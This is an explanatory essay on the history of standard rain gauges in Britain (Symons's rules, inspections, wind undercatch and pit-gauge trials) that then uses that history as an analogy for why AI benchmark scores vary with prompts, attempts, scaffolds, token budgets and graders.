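Other rules protected long records. An observer who bought a new gauge was to keep the old one in place and read both for at least two years, because otherwise the continuity of the record would be "irreparably destroyed". Symons also advised keeping a second gauge and reading it weekly or monthly to check the daily entries. Observers were never to average the two series.

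### Certificates and inspections

Symons could not make volunteers follow any of this, but he controlled what he published. In 1870 he decided to exclude anyone who had sent in wrongly added figures three years running. He also admitted to being "despotic" on one point, that amateurs should never make their own gauges, because an inaccurate instrument could spoil years of work.

From about 1864 he charged buyers 2s 6d to test a new gauge before its dispatch and supply a printed certificate. By 1888 Kew Observatory offered certificates at the same price, which added between an eighth and a quarter to the cost of a gauge. A certificate could show that the mouth and the measuring glass were accurate, but it did not cover where the buyer would put the gauge.

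Inspection visits filled that gap. Symons reached 40 stations in 1862, the first year, and more than 400 within ten years, though he could seldom visit more than 12 a week. In the autumn of 1866 he spent hours searching the rocks around Wasdale Head for 12 gauges that Isaac Fletcher had hidden there, and found none.

The gauge that Symons inspected at St Leonards in 1863 was a good instrument. He measured its mouth in four directions and got an average diameter of 5.007 inches. He then weighed the water needed to reach two marks on the glass. When the glass showed half an inch, the true depth was 0.505 inch, so the gauge read 1% low.

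The gauge's position was much worse. It stood in a yard with its rim level with the ground, and buildings sheltered it heavily on the south-east, south and south-west. Symons advised in 1888 that no shelter from the south-west was acceptable. He could quantify the faults of the glass but only describe those of the yard, which may well have caused a larger error.

woeurope.eu's *George James Symons* puts the network at 1,500 stations by 1870, so the inspections had reached little more than a quarter of them. Symons believed that the visits also influenced observers he could never hope to meet, because they knew that someone might come and publish what he found. This is plausible, although he had no comparison to support it.

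### Glaisher gauges in old age

The condemned Glaisher gauges that Mill compared with new Snowdon gauges for six years also came from inspections. The figures below show, for five of his eight pairs, the percentage by which the Glaisher gauge read above or below the Snowdon gauge paired with it, calculated from the yearly totals that Salter reprinted.

| Pair | Condition of the Glaisher gauge | 1901 | 1902 | 1903 | 1904 | 1905 | 1906 |
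|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No leak, but low for another reason | −2 | −7 | −5 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| B | Sound | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| C | Sound | +2 | +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| D | Leaking | +6 | +9 | +8 | +9 | +11 | +6 |
| E | Leaking | +6 | +14 | +34 | +47 | +40 | +33 |

The 47% excess in pair E (41.6 inches against 28.3) is unlikely to be a misprint, because the same gauge read 34% too high the year before and 40% too high the year after.

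The leaking Glaisher gauge may not account for all of the excess. In 1901 the Snowdon gauge in pair E caught 4% more than the average of the Snowdon gauges in pairs B, C and D. In 1904 it caught 9% less, and in 1906 17% less. Drier local weather or growing trees could have caused this by reducing the rain that reached both gauges. But if the Snowdon gauge alone had begun to lose water, the comparison would exaggerate the Glaisher gauge's error. If the Snowdon gauge had still caught 4% more than the average of the other three in 1904, its total would have been about 32.4 inches, and the Glaisher gauge's excess would have been 28%.

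Even 28% is far larger than any difference at Calne between gauges four or more inches wide. Glaisher gauges in good condition read much like Snowdons, but their leaks were hard to spot early. The Snowdon was preferable because its makers placed the joints so that a defective one was unlikely to let water in or out.

### Were the experiments worth the trouble?

Naylor (2024), in *Geographies of the Rain*, describes a controversy that followed the trials of 1863–1890, over the value of the experiments and of the rainfall network more generally. The history of the gauge gives some grounds for scepticism. The width trials mostly showed no difference, the best features of the Snowdon pattern owed much to ordinary use, and the network was already publishing national figures when most of its stations had never been inspected.

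But the finding of no difference was valuable because it gave Symons a good answer to critics who wanted larger gauges and could otherwise have objected to every record from a small one. It also let him keep using records from gauges of many widths, so long as he knew their height and surroundings, which he often did not. Salter still warned in 1921 that nearly all records more than 50 years old needed caution, because early gauges had other faults and information about their exposure was often missing.

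### How far the standard spread

British observers were slow to adopt a single gauge and never fully did. The Science Museum Group dates the British Rainfall Organization's adoption of the five-inch type to the 1860s. That date may be right for the width, but the Snowdon form came later. Seathwaite kept its old gauge until 1893, 31 years after the first inspection, and replaced it with a Snowdon only when it had become too dilapidated to use. Another page of the 1895 volume, transcribed by Lakes Guides, describes a Snowdon gauge that the Royal Meteorological Society added at Seathwaite after 1880, so the old gauge probably stood beside a standard one for years before it was replaced.

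The pattern probably spread more through new stations than through the replacement of old gauges. The network had 3,500 stations by 1900, so at least 2,000 of them had opened since 1870. Their observers had to buy or borrow a gauge, and could follow Symons's advice without interrupting an existing record. Not all of them did, and in 1921 Salter complained that many older patterns were still in use and that makers were still selling some to "the uninstructed".

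Formal approval seems to have come in the same year. In *The Snowdon 5 inch copper rain gauge*, Len asked other weather enthusiasts online for the date, and Adrian Hudson pointed to a notice from the *Meteorological Magazine* of July 1921, reprinted in *British Rainfall* for 1920, that called the Snowdon "the prototype of the approved gauge". The notice appeared 58 years after Ward began his trial and two years after the rainfall organisation became a branch of the Meteorological Office, which the Met Office's *British Rainfall* dates to 1919.

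"Prototype" is accurate, because the approved gauge was a family of designs. Len counted five patterns in the 1920 volume. The Bradford gauge had the Snowdon's funnel on a deeper can, for stations that observers visited less often. Mill's Seathwaite gauge put a five-inch mouth on an eight-inch body for very wet mountains. *British Rainfall* for 1912 explains that he joined the two with a long cone rolled from one sheet of metal, because the horizontal joints in earlier gauges of this kind tended to give way and let rain in. These designs kept the same width of mouth and varied the container to suit the place.

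The Meteorological Office had its own pattern, with a splayed outer can that stayed in the ground when the observer pulled off the funnel. The Science Museum Group's *Rain gauge with receiver and measuring glass* is a five-inch Mark II version from 1921. An eight-inch version also survived. Kurtyka's 1953 list of national standards has two entries for England, the eight-inch Office gauge and the five-inch Snowdon, both with rims 12 inches above the ground. By then the country had a common height but two official widths, which is roughly what the trials would justify.

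Volunteers in Britain still follow Symons's rules. The *Quick start guide*, written for rainfall observers in Scotland, explains that the national archive accepts only readings taken at 9 a.m. GMT from a standard gauge on an acceptable site. These conditions had excluded some members of the public, so the organisers created a second archive for everyone else. The Met Office's automatic gauges have a different design. Its *How we measure rainfall* describes a tipping-bucket gauge with a mouth of 750 square centimetres, about six times the area of a five-inch funnel, and a rim 45 centimetres above the ground, compared with the traditional foot (about 30 centimetres).

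Countries never agreed even on the height of the gauge. In Kurtyka's list, rim heights range from 12 inches in England and Australia to 78.8 inches in Russia. South Africa used a five-inch gauge, but mounted it four feet up. The German standard gauge stood almost five feet up, a height at which Symons's averages give a catch 5% smaller than at one foot. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, still warns in the 2018 edition of its guide that measurements from different countries are "not strictly comparable", because the gauges differ in size, shape and height.

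## Did the standard gauge measure the rain correctly?

The standard gauge reads low. At Wallingford in Oxfordshire, a modern version with its rim a foot above the grass caught 94.7% as much rain over three years as an identical gauge with its rim at ground level. This shortfall of about 5% is called undercatch, and wind causes most of it.

Ward's comparison of gauge widths could not have revealed such a loss. If wind had kept 5% of the rain out of every gauge with its rim one foot above the ground, the five-inch and 12-inch gauges would still have matched. Adding a hundred more gauges at that height would have made the average more precise, but it would still have been 5% too low.

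The height trials came closer to the truth because they varied the cause of the loss. Lowering the rim reduced the loss but also let in splashes, and the trials could not separate the two effects.

### A gauge in a pit

A pit gauge deals with both errors. It stands in a hole with its rim level with the ground, so its body no longer blocks the wind. WMO's *Measurement of Precipitation*, a chapter of the agency's guide to instruments, describes a pit whose edges are far enough from the gauge that splashes from the turf fall short of it, with a strong metal or plastic grid covering the gap. Most drops that land near the gauge fall through the grid to the floor of the pit instead of bouncing into the funnel. Researchers at Wallingford tested grids of different shapes and sizes in the 1960s, and there is now a European standard for the pit.

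Victorian observers had come close to this arrangement. A gauge with its rim two inches above the grass is mostly buried, and the one Symons inspected at St Leonards in 1863 had its rim level with the ground. But without a grid, a gauge with its rim at ground level catches splashes as well as rain.

By 1893 a meteorologist named Abbe had reviewed the evidence and judged the pit gauge the most reliable way to measure rain. Kurtyka reports his rule for the loss from an unshielded gauge:

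percentage lost = 3.32 × √H

where H is the height of the rim in feet. The rule gives a loss of 3.3% at one foot and 5.3% at 31 inches, the height of the American standard gauge. Kurtyka contrasts the 5.3% with Symons's figure of 2.7% for the same height. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of reference. Abbe measured the loss from ground level, but Symons measured it from a one-foot gauge that was itself losing rain. If Abbe's figures are also expressed relative to a one-foot gauge, the loss at 31 inches is only 2.1%.

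### Seven gauges at Wallingford

Muchan and Dixon ran their trial from August 2015 to August 2018, using three types of gauge common in Britain. An observer empties a storage gauge every morning. A tipping-bucket gauge counts small, equal portions of water, and a weighing gauge records the weight of the water as it collects. One gauge of each type stood in a pit and another at the British standard height of 0.305 m, or one foot. A seventh gauge, of the weighing type, had its rim at 1 m, the height at which British agencies had begun to install that type.

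The researchers compared each raised gauge with the pit gauge of its own type. A fault common to all tipping buckets, for example, would affect both readings and largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the wind. The last column of the table shows how much rain the pit gauge caught for every 100 mm caught by the raised gauge.

| Gauge | Rim height (m) | Catch (pit gauge = 100) | Pit catch per 100 mm in the raised gauge (mm) |
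|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.305 | 94.7 | 105.6 |
| Tipping bucket | 0.305 | 94.4 | 105.9 |
| Weighing | 0.305 | 93.7 | 106.7 |
| Weighing | 1.0 | 87.3 | 114.5 |

The three types of gauge lost almost the same share of the rain when they were at the same height. Raising the weighing gauge from a foot to a metre doubled its loss.

The losses varied widely from month to month. Among the one-foot gauges, the smallest monthly loss was 1.4%, in the storage gauge in May 2018, and the largest was 10.4%, in the tipping-bucket gauge in December 2015. The metre-high gauge's monthly losses ranged from 5.5% to 19.6%. All the raised gauges lost the most in winter.

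Muchan and Dixon also examined 282 separate falls of rain. Losses tended to be larger in stronger wind and smaller in heavier rain, but both relationships were weak. In two falls of light rain, the weighing gauge lost 15–20% at one foot and 25–30% at one metre. In two heavy falls it lost only 3–4% and 5–8%. During the heaviest, which caused some flooding in Wallingford, the metre-high gauge lost up to 8% while the wind was strong and only 1.5% later.

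Some of the scatter probably comes from averaging the wind over a whole fall of rain. Pollock, O'Donnell and colleagues divided three large storms into shorter intervals and found that wind speed explained 81% of the variation in catch (*Quantifying and Mitigating Wind-Induced Undercatch in Rainfall Measurements*, 2018). This relationship is much stronger, but three selected storms are too few to show that it holds in ordinary rain.

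The Wallingford trial shared one of the weaknesses of Ward's, because it had only one gauge of each type at each height. Pollock and colleagues provide some reassurance about the pit gauges. They put two of the same model in one pit near Newcastle, and over 35 falls of rain the readings differed by 0.24 mm on average, little more than one tip of the bucket.

Their other results show how much the site matters. At the farm near Newcastle, a straight-sided gauge half a metre high caught 9.4% less than the pit gauge. At Talla Water, 440 m up in the hills of southern Scotland, where the average wind is about twice as strong, the same type of gauge caught more than 23% less. Gauges with a tapered body, which disturbs the air less, caught 3.4% less at the farm and 11.2% less in the hills. The pit gauges were also tapered, so the figures for the straight-sided gauge may include a small difference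 between makes. The Snowdon gauge is straight-sided too, but its rim is closer to the ground, out of the strongest wind.

At Talla Water, the straight-sided gauge caught less rain than the pit gauge even in a light wind. A poster from Newcastle University reports that the gauge caught only 82% as much in one fall with winds of no more than 3 metres per second, compared with 78% in a much windier fall.

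### How much of Symons's extra catch was rain?

Symons's gauges at two inches above the ground caught 5% more water than a gauge at one foot, but the Victorian trials left open whether some of the extra was splash. At Wallingford, the pit gauge, which had a grid to keep splashes out, caught 5.6% more than the standard storage gauge, so all of the extra water in Symons's gauges could have been rain.

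Symons's five extra points were probably not quite all rain, because even a two-inch gauge loses some rain to the wind. Abbe's square-root rule gives an estimate of how much. If the loss is 5.3% at one foot, the rule gives 2.2% at two inches. The two-inch gauge should then catch 97.8% of the true fall and the one-foot gauge 94.7%, a ratio of 103.3 to 100. On this estimate, about 3.3 of the five points were rain and 1.7 were splash. This is at least plausible, since the WMO's typical figure for splashing is 1–2%. The rule is also fairly accurate higher up. It predicts a loss of 11.4% for the weighing gauge at one metre, and Muchan and Dixon measured 12.7%.

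The weak point is the assumption that Symons's sites were about as windy as Wallingford. If the one-foot gauges there lost 2%, the true fall was 102 on his scale, and at least three of the five points must have come from splashes or some other error. If they lost 10%, the true fall was 111, and the two-inch gauge still missed a good deal of the rain. Muchan and Dixon cite earlier work that put undercatch across the UK at 1% to 16%, a range that includes both figures.

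A loss of around 5% seems ordinary for lowland Britain. Earlier studies at Wallingford found 6.6% and 5.4%, and one in Northern Ireland found 5%. Symons averaged results from several places, so around 5% is a reasonable guess for his sites, though not a measurement of them. Setting the rim one foot above the ground kept out most splashes, but if these estimates are right, it lost more rain than those splashes would have added.

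### Evidence from lakes and rivers

A pit gauge shares some errors with the gauge above ground. For example, both lose the film of water that stays on the funnel after each shower, so this loss hardly affects the figure of 94.7%. Muchan and Dixon designed their trial to isolate the effect of wind and make no claim about other errors.

Finding an error that all gauges share requires measuring the same water another way. Rain raises the level of a lake without passing through a funnel. A lysimeter, a container of soil used to track the water going in and out, can also show how much rain has arrived. Rodda (1971), in *Report on Precipitation*, records that researchers had compared many types of gauge with one another, and that gauges read too low when checked against lakes and lysimeters. He concluded, 108 years after Ward began his trial, that rainfall measurements were "neither reliable nor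 accurate" and that hydrologists had been wrong to assume otherwise.

Pollock reports in *Accurate Rainfall measurement* that rivers in several Cumbrian basins carried away significantly more water than the gauges had recorded as rain, even after allowing for other factors. On some days people could see rain falling while the gauges collected none.

Suppose 2,000 mm of rain falls on a river basin in a year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 1,600 mm runs into the river. Gauges that miss 23% of the rain will record 1,540 mm, less than the river carries, so something must be wrong. Gauges that miss 10% will record 1,800 mm, which is possible, and a hydrologist who trusted that total would conclude that 200 mm had evaporated instead of 400. River flow can therefore reveal a large undercatch, but a moderate one may be mistaken for an error in the estimate of evaporation. The pit gauge measures the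 loss caused by wind more precisely, while lakes and rivers can reveal errors that it shares with other gauges.

### Comparing national gauges

The WMO applied the same idea internationally. *The WMO precipitation measurement intercomparisons* (Sevruk, Ondrás and Chvíla, 2009) reviews the comparisons the agency organised between 1955 and 2008. An early one used what Rodda calls an interim reference gauge. This was probably the kind of "international" gauge described on the University of Reading's *Precipitation measurements* page, a Snowdon gauge raised to one metre inside a wind shield. A shield reduces the loss to wind without eliminating it, so a national gauge could match such a reference and still read low.

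According to Rodda, recognition of the wind error had led the WMO to adopt the pit gauge for a new programme by 1971. Muchan and Dixon report that participants set national gauges beside pit gauges and found that the national gauges caught 0–30% less rain than the pit gauges.

Gauges that have never stood together can be compared through a shared reference. Suppose one country's gauge catches 95% as much as a pit gauge and its neighbour's catches 88%. If 1,000 mm falls on both sides of the border, the two countries' maps will show 950 mm and 880 mm. The pit comparisons show that this apparent difference in climate comes from the gauges. But the percentages depend on the wind at each test site, so neither country could apply its figure everywhere.

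Pit gauges suit rain but not snow, for which the WMO's reference is a shielded gauge inside two octagonal fences. A pit also doesn't test whether an automatic gauge correctly counts the water it catches. Vuerich describes a later two-stage comparison of gauges that measure how hard rain is falling. Laboratories in France, the Netherlands and Italy tested the instruments in 2004–2005, before a field comparison. A laboratory can pour a known amount of water through a gauge, which separates errors in counting the water from errors in catching it.

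### In defence of a steady error

The standard gauge is still useful, because a steady loss does not hide a trend, and anyone who knows the size of the loss can correct for it. The long-term average in the pit gauge at Wallingford is 611 mm a year. A standard gauge that caught 94.7% of that would read 579 mm, and dividing by 0.947 would restore the missing 32 mm.

The University of Reading's observatory follows this reasoning. It has a Snowdon gauge in a pit and an identical one at the standard height, and observers read both every morning. The pit gauge's record begins in 1968, but the observatory still uses the standard gauge's total as its climate reference value, in a record that goes back to 1908.

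This defence depends on the loss staying constant, and it is only roughly constant. If the wind strengthened enough to raise the undercatch from 5% to 7%, an unchanged rainfall would appear to have decreased by 2%. A fixed correction can also make a single month's figure less accurate. In May 2018 the storage gauge at Wallingford read 1.4% low, and dividing that month's total by 0.947 would have made it 4.1% too high. The WMO warns that adjustments may increase the error, and recommends publishing the original figures alongside the corrected ones.

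Comparisons between places are harder to defend than trends at one site. With UK losses of 1–16%, two stations that each received 1,000 mm could record 990 mm and 840 mm, even if both used the standard gauge at the standard height. Symons's rules removed differences caused by the instrument, but some sites were still windier than others.

### A taller gauge and a broken record

From 2013, British agencies often replaced tipping-bucket gauges with weighing gauges because these can record smaller amounts, measure snow better and need fewer maintenance visits. A weighing gauge also needs a large container, which makes it tall, and the agencies set the rims at one metre above the ground instead of the usual one foot.

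On Muchan and Dixon's averages, that change would reduce the catch from 94.4% to 87.3% of the pit gauge's. With 600 mm of real rain a year, the recorded total would drop by 7.5%, from 566 mm to 524 mm. Someone who did not know about the new gauge might conclude, as Glaisher had in 1859, that rainfall was declining. The change in height would cause most of this drop, since the wind would have lowered the recorded total by less than 1% if the agencies had kept the rim at one foot.

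Observers can measure the size of such a break at the site where it happens by dual running, which means using the old and new gauges together for a time. Symons had asked for at least two years of dual running. A short overlap can mislead because the loss changes with the season. In September 2015 the metre-high gauge at Wallingford lost only 5.5%. Correcting the whole three-year record from that month alone would still have left the total nearly 8% too low.

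The Met Office kept five-inch gauges beside its tipping buckets when it automated its main stations in the 1980s and 1990s, to continue a long, consistent record. It later found this impractical, and many automatic sites now report only the tipping bucket's total. The change is understandable, because someone has to empty a storage gauge, and automation was meant to save that work.

Running the old and new gauges side by side allows their records to be joined, but it does not correct either one. If the old gauge missed 5% of the rain, the joined record will also be 5% low. Adding a pit gauge during the overlap would measure how much rain each gauge loses to wind. Muchan and Dixon accept that a pit at every station is unrealistic. They recommend either keeping replacement gauges at the standard height or building a network of reference pits around the country, with full records of each site.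 They did not offer a correction formula from their three years of data, because the losses were too weakly related to wind and rain intensity and any formula would have applied only to Wallingford.

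## Why does one AI evaluation give different scores in different laboratories?

Laboratories make different choices about the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the scaffold, the budget, the grader, the version of the test and the service they use to reach the model. Each choice can change a score, much as a rain gauge's width, height and shape changed how much rain it caught. Chance changes scores too, so a reader has to know how large its effect is before judging the effects of these choices.

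### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 independent questions correctly. The standard error of that score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. It is the typical distance between this score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. In about 19 cases out of 20, the distance is less than two standard errors, or roughly 4.3 points. Smaller tests are less precise. At the same 60%, the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond give a standard error of 3.5 points.

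The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. In the extreme case, a model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. A test of 500 questions in groups of four then provides only 125 independent results, and the standard error doubles to 4.4 points.

The 2.2 points also include variation from the choice of test questions, which doesn't contribute to the gap between two laboratories that run the same test. If the model always solves the same 300 questions and always fails the other 200, both laboratories will get exactly 60%. If it has a 60% chance of solving each question, each laboratory's score will vary by the full 2.2 points. Real models fall somewhere in between, so a gap between two laboratories can be better evidence of a difference in procedure than their separate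 margins of error suggest.

The formula does not account for faults in the procedure. If a grader rejects one correct answer in twenty, a true score of 60% is reported as 57%, however many questions the test has.

### Two set-ups on the same questions

A laboratory that wants to know whether a new scaffold raises scores should run the old and new scaffolds on the same questions. Suppose the old scaffold solves 300 of 500 questions and the new one solves 320, a difference of 4 percentage points. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

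With the same questions, the laboratory can compare the results one by one. Say that both set-ups solve 290 questions and both fail 170. B alone solves 30, and A alone solves 10. The 460 questions with matching results say nothing about which set-up is better, so only the other 40 contribute to the standard error of the difference:

√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 500) / 500 = 0.0125

The standard error is now about 1.3 points, so the same 4-point difference is more than three standard errors from zero. Ward's comparison had the same advantage, because all his gauges stood on one lawn in the same showers.

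METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used paired comparisons when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect. Comparing scores task by task, it found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. The difference for o3 was not clear from METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, with widely overlapping margins of 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150. On a newer set of tasks, its two horizons were 116 and 119 minutes, so the effect may have depended on the tasks.

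### Prompt wording and sampling settings

Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words), and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up showed variation in the same range. Because the prompt and the temperature both varied, the test gives no separate figure for temperature.

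*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a larger experiment that did find an effect of wording. In it, 38 models took a graduate economics exam, with about 11,350 answers in each condition. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.2%, perhaps because models reason better when they write out the steps. Adding a red herring to the question lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, but that changes the task as well as the prompt.

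Small changes to a single question can affect scores on it far more than the average suggests. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of four prompts that need the same skill but differ in names, order or visual details. In one group, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 tries at that variant were wrong, compared with only 11 of 324 tries at the other three. These effects partly cancel out over a whole test, which may be why rewording a prompt often changes the total score so little.

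The form of the answer has a larger effect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. When the questions were open, models scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias, 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The grading also changed, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open ones. The differences therefore reflect both changes, and they don't mean that a model becomes less biased when the options are removed.

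### How many attempts count

Kelly and colleagues built their test to measure consistency. It has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four, and most people find the prompts easy. In one, the model must work out how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of the 18 models.

The strict score is the chance that a model succeeds on four tries at each of the four prompts in a group, 16 tries in all. If a model solves one prompt c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six all succeed is

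C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. With six successes the chance is 1, but with five it is 5/15, or one third. To get the score for the group, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four chances together. A single failure in a group's 24 tries therefore cuts the group's score to a third.

| Model | Correct on one try (%) | Correct on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
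| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked 12th, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and 29.4 points on the strict measure. Part of this gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of its tries, but this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

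If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try, it would succeed 16 times in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it tends to fail the same few prompts repeatedly, so its failures fall in fewer groups of 16 tries. Two models with the same single-try score can therefore have quite different strict scores.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong. A single human rater also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly.

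Extra attempts raise the score when only the best one counts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was right. Compared with counting only the first submission, this raised scores by 6.4 points on the mathematics test FrontierMath, 14.4 on the software test SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

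The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 9.3 points when models received no feedback and 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct. A laboratory that gives this feedback measures how well a model can search for an answer with help from an answer key. That can be a fair test of breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows when an attempt has worked, but it is a poor guide to tasks where nobody can check the answer.

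### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold supplies a model with tools and memory, and can also control when the model plans or checks its work. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two made the model write a plan first. On the harder tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

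The 28-point gap needs some caution. A software fault had stopped many of Opus's runs, mostly under the planning scaffolds. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers instead of leaving them out, the gap halved to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, including a web browser where the others had a search tool, so the tools may explain part of the gap.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not show this. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues also found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that the best scaffold depends on the model. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a scaffold made for software repair beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

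Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that, after allowing for cost and differences between tests, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. On most tests, the models' ranking also changed considerably from one scaffold to another. The comparison is rough because most scaffolds appeared on only one test, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test. Using the same scaffold for every model would make scores comparable, but it might not be fair, because the chosen scaffold could favour one developer's models.

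Gringras found smaller average effects in question-based safety evaluations. ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each changed the combined safety score by less than a point. A third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. It lowered the combined score by 7.3 points, largely because it dropped the answer options from most of the parts, turning multiple-choice questions into open ones.

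Individual models also differ widely from that average. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a laboratory that tested only one of them would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Token budgets and computing resources

A model fails a task if it runs out of tokens before finishing, even if it was close to a solution. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than usual and measured the gain over the largest budget typical of published evaluations.

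| Test | Usual maximum (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so each is worth 8 points. Scores on the two software tests rose little because their usual token limit was already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two tests by about 25%. A laboratory that stops at 1 million tokens would therefore miss much of what a model can do, while one that stops at 16 million would miss very little.

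On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI set a limit of a weighted total of 500,000 tokens. Either this limit or the scaffold could plausibly explain the seven-point difference between CAISI's score and DeepSeek's.

Budgets also affect estimates of progress. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon (which AISI defines as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In earlier work on hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there was no natural budget at which to stop.

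Developers also offer settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that changing this setting from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon reduced its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. In 21 of 36 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made with older models, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

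An agent's score can also depend on the resources of the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench experiment in which removing all resource limits raised the score by 6 points. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Beyond that, the model could try approaches that needed large software packages, and its success rate rose by almost 4 points. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

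### Graders

When a grading program cannot find the chosen letter in a reply to a multiple-choice question, a fallback rule decides the score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) shows that changing only this rule, on the same replies, moved accuracy by up to 22 points on the MMAD test. On other tests the change was about 1 to 9 points.

An invented example shows how the effect can become so large. Suppose a model's replies ramble, and the program can't find a letter in 44% of its replies to questions with two options. The program could count all of these as wrong. If it instead picks a letter at random for each, about half will be right, and the score will be about 22 points higher for the same replies.

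Language models are fairly accurate graders when an answer is clearly right or wrong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 grader designs, whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Changing only the grading model altered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items, where two grading models disagreed 36.5% of the time. The choice of grader should therefore matter most in evaluations that call for judgement, as many safety evaluations do.

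Graders can also change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that replacing a grading model with a newer one from the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Repeating the grading and averaging the results made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

The grading rule can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. Gringras found that using a keyword search to detect refusals, instead of a language model, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers that their grader had rejected, and it disagreed with only 3% of those rejections. This suggests that few of the rejected answers were correct, but the check could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

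### New versions of a test

Test makers revise their tasks when they find mistakes or when models begin to solve all of them. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest tier had errors. If a faulty problem always counts as a failure, a perfect model could score no more than 57% on the easier tiers. Epoch AI rescales the old scores to allow for this, and uses only the new score for a model tested on both versions.

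METR revised its task collection in 2026, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 and removing or correcting many old ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, progress since 2023 appeared faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR changed its testing software at the same time but attributes only a small share of the difference to this change.

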